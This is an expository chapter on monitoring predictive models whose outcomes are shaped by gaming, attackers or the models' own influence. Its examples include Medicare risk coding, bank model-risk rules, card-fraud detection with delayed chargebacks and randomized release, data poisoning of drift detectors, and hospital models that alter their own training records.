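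The comparison is also limited because some of the insurers' additional diagnoses are accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every illness, and CMS fitted the payment formula to their less complete records. More thorough recording can therefore distort risk scores as gaming does, even when it is honest, and lead to overpayment. When those doctors fail to record a disease, the formula attributes its cost to the patient's age or other diagnoses and so pays too much for those. An insurer that records everything collects both the inflated amounts and the payment for the disease.

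Medical tests help distinguish thorough recording from exaggeration. In research cited by MedPAC, Oseran and colleagues found from laboratory results and medical records that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans. Another study, however, found that private plans recorded obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes was in fact more common in private plans, so the records were not entirely wrong.

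Treatment data can also help check whether recorded diagnoses are accurate. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) compares plans in the same areas and ranks them by how many diagnoses they recorded for people who had switched from traditional Medicare. The plans that recorded the most diagnoses provided the relevant procedures and prescriptions less often. Exaggerated records would produce this pattern, although milder illness or poor care could also contribute.

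CMS has tried to make the score harder to game by changing its weights. A new payment formula, introduced in stages from 2024, drops some of the diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. It also pays the same for diabetes with or without complications, which removes the reward for recording a more severe form. This resembles the strategy-robust rule tested in Kenya. Geruso had recommended in a UT Austin news release (2015) that payment formulas give less weight to the conditions most open to manipulation. Using 2021 records, Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026) found in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* that the new formula lowered average scores by 5.8%, with large differences between insurers. According to MedPAC, the gap with traditional Medicare, before the official cut, fell from 17% in 2023 to 14% in 2024.

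Insurers' allies dispute these estimates. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the effect of additional coding at 1.5 to 2%, compared with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10%. Buck also cites an industry report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments in 2024, with no change in the programme itself.

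The memo does not say whether the CMS figure describes the gap before or after the official cut. If it is before, a cut of 5.9% is far too large. If it is after, the right comparison is with MedPAC's current 4%, and the two sides are only about two percentage points apart. Buck's point about method is stronger. MedPAC compares people who are alike in age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the insurance programme for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution, and attributes all remaining differences in scores to coding, though some could be real differences in health. But MedPAC reports that adding further characteristics hardly changed its result, and that several recent studies with other methods found slightly larger effects.

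A uniform cut would be unfair even if the average were correct. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that lost money because their additional coding was below the official cut. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the comparison population and kept most of the gain.

### What regulators require

American bank regulators expected lenders to monitor their models under 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), that guidance had three elements of validation: a check of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with results. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other agencies.

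The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps all three elements. Monitoring should consider changes in products, clients, data and market conditions, and a stability index is useful for this. The table of defaults by month of lending is a form of outcomes analysis. The guidance sets no alarm level for either and does not mention borrowers who adapt to a score.

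The guidance also has less force than a rule. It states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 had no size threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to ask for information, but it still covers traditional statistical scores and other AI models.

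The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for these systems apply from December 2, 2027. If a system continues to learn after its release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence future inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a scorecard that a bank refits by hand every two years, although such a scorecard also learns from loans that its predecessor approved.

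Article 15 also requires a system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses, for example by planting false training data. A bot operator fits that description better than a borrower who makes extra calls on her own phone.

Under Article 72, the company that provides a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A bank that develops its own score has the default records it needs, but a company that sells scores to lenders may depend on the lenders for these records. The article does not prescribe a statistic, but a provider that reported only the stability index would struggle to show that its score was still accurate. The index would be zero even for the lender whose default rate had risen from 5.5% to 8.25%.

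## Monitoring card-fraud models whose opponents adapt

People try stolen cards every day and repeat whatever gets past the card-fraud models. This deliberate adaptation differs from a recession, which can make a credit score less accurate without anyone intending to mislead the lender. The teams that run fraud models also learn about the models' mistakes late, because a cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge.

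### From payment to chargeback

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on one that their industrial partner runs. The system first spends a few milliseconds checking details such as the PIN, the balance and whether the card is blocked. It then uses simple rules to refuse payments that are very likely to be fraudulent. The remaining payments go through before the system compares each one with the cardholder's earlier purchases. A statistical model estimates the probability of fraud, and rules that investigators write by hand add further scores. For example, a rule might give a high score to a purchase made less than an hour after another on a different continent. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, mark the payments as genuine or fraudulent, and block any card that a thief has used.

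Other firms let the model refuse payments before they go through. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, does this with its product Radar. In the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, gives the example of a model that blocks every payment with a score above 50. The rest go through, and the shop sends the goods. If the cardholder later disputes a payment, the card processor takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback), and the shop bears the loss.

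Cardholders may take two months to dispute a payment, so in Manapat's example the team trains and tests its model only on payments at least 60 days old. The training and test data for a model deployed on December 31 therefore include no payments from the Christmas shopping season.

Delays in reporting fraud do the most harm when an attack begins. Suppose a shop normally suffers 100 frauds a week, and cardholders report 10% of them within a week and half within a month. An attack then raises the number to 300. A week later, the team has 30 reports for the week of the attack, fewer than the 50 it has for an ordinary week a month earlier, so fraud seems to have fallen. The team should compare weeks at the same age, as a lender does when it groups loans by month. An ordinary week produces about 10 reports in its first seven days, so 30 is alarming. A smaller attack that raised fraud to 130 would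 produce only about 13 early reports, an increase that could easily be chance.

Blocked payments produce no fraud reports, because cardholders have no charge to dispute. As with refused loans, the firm doesn't learn whether its decision was right.

### Quick feedback and slow labels

Investigators' telephone calls provide labels much sooner than disputes do, but only for a few payments that the system has already flagged as risky. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to combine the two kinds of label. They used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders from 2013 and 2014–15, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the labels of all other payments arrived after a week.

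The researchers trained one model on the last 15 days of investigators' feedback and another on eight days of older payments with complete labels, then averaged the two estimated probabilities of fraud. If they had trained a single model on all the labelled payments, the feedback would have had little influence, because the 2014–15 data contain roughly 180,000 payments a day. The table shows the average number of fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day.

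| Training data | 2014–15 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Older payments only | 25 | 21 |
| Older payments and feedback in one model | 25 | 22 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| Two separate models, averaged | 37 | 35 |
| All payments from the past week, with correct labels | 30 | 25 |

The model in the last row is an ideal that no firm could achieve, because it requires an immediate label for every payment. Although it was the best at ranking all payments by risk, it found fewer fraudulent cards than the two separate models. Most payments are plainly genuine, so a model trained on all of them learns little about the suspicious cases that investigators have to sort out.

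Feedback also helped the system adapt. The researchers created sudden changes by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the change, the share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 12.5% with the model trained on older payments, but by 7.7% with the averaged models. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) likewise combines a feedback model with a delayed one.

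A higher success rate among the checked cards may reflect more fraud rather than a better model, because a day with more fraud offers more to find. The rate peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest dividing the rate by the highest rate possible. If only 50 cards were fraudulent and investigators found 40 of them in 100 checks, the rate rises from 40% to 80% after this adjustment. But the team learns how many cards were fraudulent only after the disputes arrive.

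Feedback also misses new kinds of fraud that get low scores, because investigators call cardholders only about payments that the system flags. The researchers tried to correct this by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators seldom check. With the feedback model, this reduced the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 from 32 to 26, because it weakened the influence of the riskiest payments, which are the most useful for choosing whom to call.

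Random checks would provide more representative labels, but *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) rejects them as impractical because investigators would have to spend time on many uninteresting payments. A firm that blocks payments automatically can get random labels with less work for investigators by letting through, at random, some payments it would otherwise block and waiting for disputes.

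### Releasing blocked payments at random

Manapat describes what can happen without such a test. A firm trains a model, uses it for a year and then trains another in the same way on newer data, but the second model is much worse. The first model had blocked the frauds it recognised, so they were missing from the newer data, and the second model learned mainly from frauds that the first had missed. People often assume that fraudsters have adapted, but Manapat says that adaptation did not explain such a large drop. If the second model replaces the first, it may approve frauds that used to be easy to catch.

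Suppose a firm blocks 10,000 payments, then releases 100 of them at random. After two months, 30 have proved fraudulent. The firm can estimate that about 3,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and that the other 7,000 came from good customers. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the true number of frauds is probably between 2,100 and 3,900.

Each released payment stands for 100 blocked ones, so the firm gives it a weight of 100 when it evaluates or retrains the model. If disputes also reveal 1,000 frauds among the approved payments, there were about 4,000 frauds in total and the model caught three-quarters of them. Without the random release, the firm would know it had missed 1,000 frauds but not whether that was a quarter of the total or a tenth.

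Manapat's basic version releases 5% of all blocked payments and gives each a weight of 20. He recommends releasing more payments with scores near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each payment's weight is then one divided by its chance of release. This example divides the 10,000 blocked payments into two groups:

| Score | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Fraudulent | Weight | Estimated frauds | Estimated good customers |
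|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69 | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 36 | 20 | 720 | 5,280 |
| 70–100 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 23 | 100 | 2,300 | 1,700 |

The firm can now estimate what would happen if it blocked only payments that score 70 or more. Suppose each fraud costs $80 and each genuine sale earns $10. The change would bring in about $52,800 from good customers and cost about $57,600 in fraud. The estimate of 720 frauds could be wrong by about 220, so the two amounts are too close for the firm to tell whether the change would make money. The case for still blocking payments that score 70 or more is much clearer, since allowing them would cost about $184,000 in fraud and earn $17,000.

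The test lets through 59 frauds, which cost $4,720. A larger sample would give a narrower margin but cost more, and Manapat suggests that a risk team set a monthly budget for such losses. Shops normally pay for chargebacks, so a payment firm that runs the test should arguably repay them for the frauds it deliberately lets through. The firm may also need to limit the value of released payments, since a criminal who makes thousands of attempts can expect a few to get through.

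Released payments don't always produce an outcome. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* lists authentication and authorization as separate stages, so a payment that passes the fraud model can still fail at another stage. Labels can also be wrong, because cardholders overlook some fraudulent charges and dispute some genuine ones. If a payment has a weight of 100, a wrong label changes the estimate by 100 payments.

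The same difficulties affect vendors' claims about newer systems. Stripe claims that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions raised its detection rate for card testing on its largest users from 59% to 97%, according to the financial technology newsletter WhiteSight. Card testing means making many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe also says that false declines did not rise and that these attacks fell by 80% on its network while rising across the industry.

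These are Stripe's own figures, and the newsletter does not explain how the company measured them. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many attacks the system missed, and measuring false declines requires knowing which blocked payments were genuine. Attacks could also have fallen because some criminals moved to other payment firms, which would help Stripe's customers but not reduce fraud overall.

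### Holdouts in recommender systems

An earlier talk by Manapat with the same title compares fraud models to models that rank advertisements and search results, which also change the outcomes used to judge them. A recommender can use the same remedy by showing a few items at random. This does less harm than letting fraud through, because the usual result is a weaker suggestion.

The main difficulty is the number of items. Suppose an online bookshop reserves one of the twenty places on its front page for a title chosen at random from 10,000. After a million visits, each title has appeared about 100 times. A book that 2% of visitors would click on gets two clicks on average and has a 13% chance of getting none. The shop would learn more by showing promising books more often and weighting clicks to correct for the difference. But every book needs some chance of appearing, because weighting can't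 show how visitors would have responded to a book that nobody saw.

A recommender's operator can also hold out people instead of places on the page, for example by leaving a random 1% of users on a fixed, simple ranking for a year and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. This shows how the recommender changes what people do over time, which a random item on the front page cannot show. A short test may miss slow changes like those after the bedtime campaign. Like the experiments on social media feeds, the comparison does not measure the recommender's effect on producers.

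### Retraining on an attacker's data

Retraining helps a fraud model recognise new tricks, but it can also teach the model to treat some fraud as genuine. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment that nobody disputes within the waiting period enters the training data as genuine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 payments with an unusual pattern are fraudulent, but cardholders notice only 100 of them. The next model learns a fraud rate of 10% for that pattern instead of 30%, and may approve more such payments. This can happen by accident, but when an attacker deliberately adds false data to change what a model learns, it is called a poisoning attack.

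The team can miss slow changes if it compares each month only with the one before. Suppose one kind of payment grows from 10% to 34% of the total over a year, by two percentage points a month. The population stability index between consecutive months stays below 0.005, far below the usual alarm level of 0.10. Between the beginning and the end of the year, it is 0.37. Comparing each month with a fixed reference month would reveal the change, but not whether an attacker or the shop's expansion into a new market caused it.

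Fraudsters look for payments that a firm's particular model will approve, whereas seasonal changes such as Christmas shopping happen whatever model the firm uses. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors ignore this dependence on the model and that attackers can manipulate the detectors too. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used detectors miss some patterns of change altogether, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing has changed.

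Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that ignores attacks but still notices ordinary drift. They distinguish isolated false records, which mostly slow the model's adaptation to real changes, from groups of false records that form a consistent pattern. These groups are more dangerous because they resemble a real change, and the model may adapt to them.

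The detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce recent data. If its errors on new data start to follow a different trend, it signals drift. To resist poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme records on its training and temporarily ignores features that seem corrupted. This defense assumes that attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data, while real changes become more common over time.

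The researchers compared the new detector with five existing ones on six artificial and six real data sets, covering subjects such as particle physics and attacks on computer networks. None involved card payments. They poisoned the data themselves, either by giving 5 to 25% of records a wrong label or by inserting up to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. The false patterns did more damage than the wrong labels, even though they added at most 25,000 records to data sets of at least a million. The new detector ranked first on all twelve data sets under both kinds of poisoning.

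That ranking is encouraging, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the published robustness scores appear to be reversed relative to their definition. The simulated attackers also did not adapt to the detector. A patient fraudster could violate the detector's assumption by making an attack grow steadily, as a real change would. A payment firm would have to test the method on its own data before using it to decide when to retrain.

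### Hospital models that change their own records

A team that has learned to suspect attackers can overlook the effects of its own success. Suppose a hospital model finds 100 patients with a 50% risk of death, and its warning prompts treatment that halves the risk. Because 25 die instead of 50, the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. After retraining on these records, it gives similar patients a risk of 25%. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, the next 100 similar patients get no extra treatment and about 50 die.

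Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. They set the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm.

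After one retraining, the model that predicted death lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, probably because successful treatment made some very ill patients look like ordinary survivors in the records. The retrained model then had to flag more people to catch the same share of deaths. Among 1,000 survivors, a fall in specificity from 80 to 60% would double false alarms from 200 to 400.

One model can also make another less accurate. Doctors who use a model to prevent kidney injury also prevent some deaths, which changes the records that a later mortality model learns from. In the simulation, a mortality model trained on such records lost 8 to 15% of its specificity. When doctors used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%.

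Hospitals can still benefit from retraining their models, despite these results. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a fixed model with regularly retrained ones on data from 2018 to 2023. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a patient who needs admission above one who doesn't. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) studied a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. A fixed version triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one kept predicting risks accurately.

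The difference probably depends on how much the model changes the outcomes. Retraining is useful when patients or hospital practices change for other reasons, but dangerous when the records reflect treatments the model prompted. Vaid and colleagues had to assume how doctors would respond, so their figures show how serious the problem could be but don't measure how much accuracy a typical hospital loses.

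Hospitals can reduce the risk by recording which predictions influenced care. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends tracking the affected patients. According to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), statistical methods can then adjust a model's measured performance for the effects of treatment. But the adjustment still depends on assumptions, because a record that a doctor saw a warning does not show what the doctor would have done without it. Hospitals also have less freedom to withhold effective treatment at random than payment firms have to let small purchases through.

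Fraud teams can make the same mistake if they label a blocked payment genuine because it had no chargeback. A model retrained on those labels would then score the most suspicious payments as safe.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm may mean an attack, a change in customers' habits or damage from an earlier retraining. The best first response limits losses and is easy to reverse.

A firm should therefore delay suspicious payouts that it could not recover later. It might hold a payment to a new merchant for three days, or a shop might wait before sending an expensive television. At 10% annual interest, holding $1 million for three days costs about $820. That is small compared with a large fraud, but a small merchant may need the money to pay its staff, so the delay should apply only where the risk is high. A similar delay would have helped the traders who lost their bets on "Earrings", since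 Kalshi paid out a day before Spotify removed the fake plays.

During the delay, the team should check the model on data the attacker cannot affect, such as payments from before the attack whose dispute period has ended. The team can use these to tell whether retraining has damaged the model, but not whether it detects a new kind of fraud. For that, the team needs recent payments that investigators have checked by calling the cardholder on a number that was on file before the attack.

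The team should also run a frozen older model on the same payments as the current one. It should leave out payments that either model saw in training, since those would make that model look better than it is. The comparison helps to narrow down the cause:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The current model misses frauds that the older one catches | Retraining on poisoned or incomplete data | Roll back to the older model |
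| Both models miss the same confirmed frauds | A new kind of fraud | Add a temporary rule, then retrain on confirmed cases |
| Both models flag many payments that prove genuine | A change in customers' habits | Retrain on recent confirmed payments |

A temporary rule is often the fastest fix. In the system Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators can write one as soon as they recognise a pattern, whereas the model is usually retrained only at the end of the day. Investigators also remove rules that cause too many false alarms. A rule gives the team time to collect labels, but it does not replace retraining because it catches only the pattern its author had in mind.

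Rolling back is safer when the new model has become worse on trusted data, though the older model may miss recent frauds. In a test by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues with a 15-day delay in the labels, a model that was never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in the 2014–15 data. A model retrained on older payments found 24, and combining it with a model trained on investigators' feedback raised the number to 38. Losing the feedback model would therefore reduce detection much more than going back to an older version of the retrained model.

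If no available model is reliable, the team may have to switch off automatic decisions temporarily. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts when the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of warnings. A payment firm could send more cases to investigators instead, but they can check only a few each day. The firm also has to remove the suspect records from the training data before it restarts automatic retraining, or the restored model will learn from them again.
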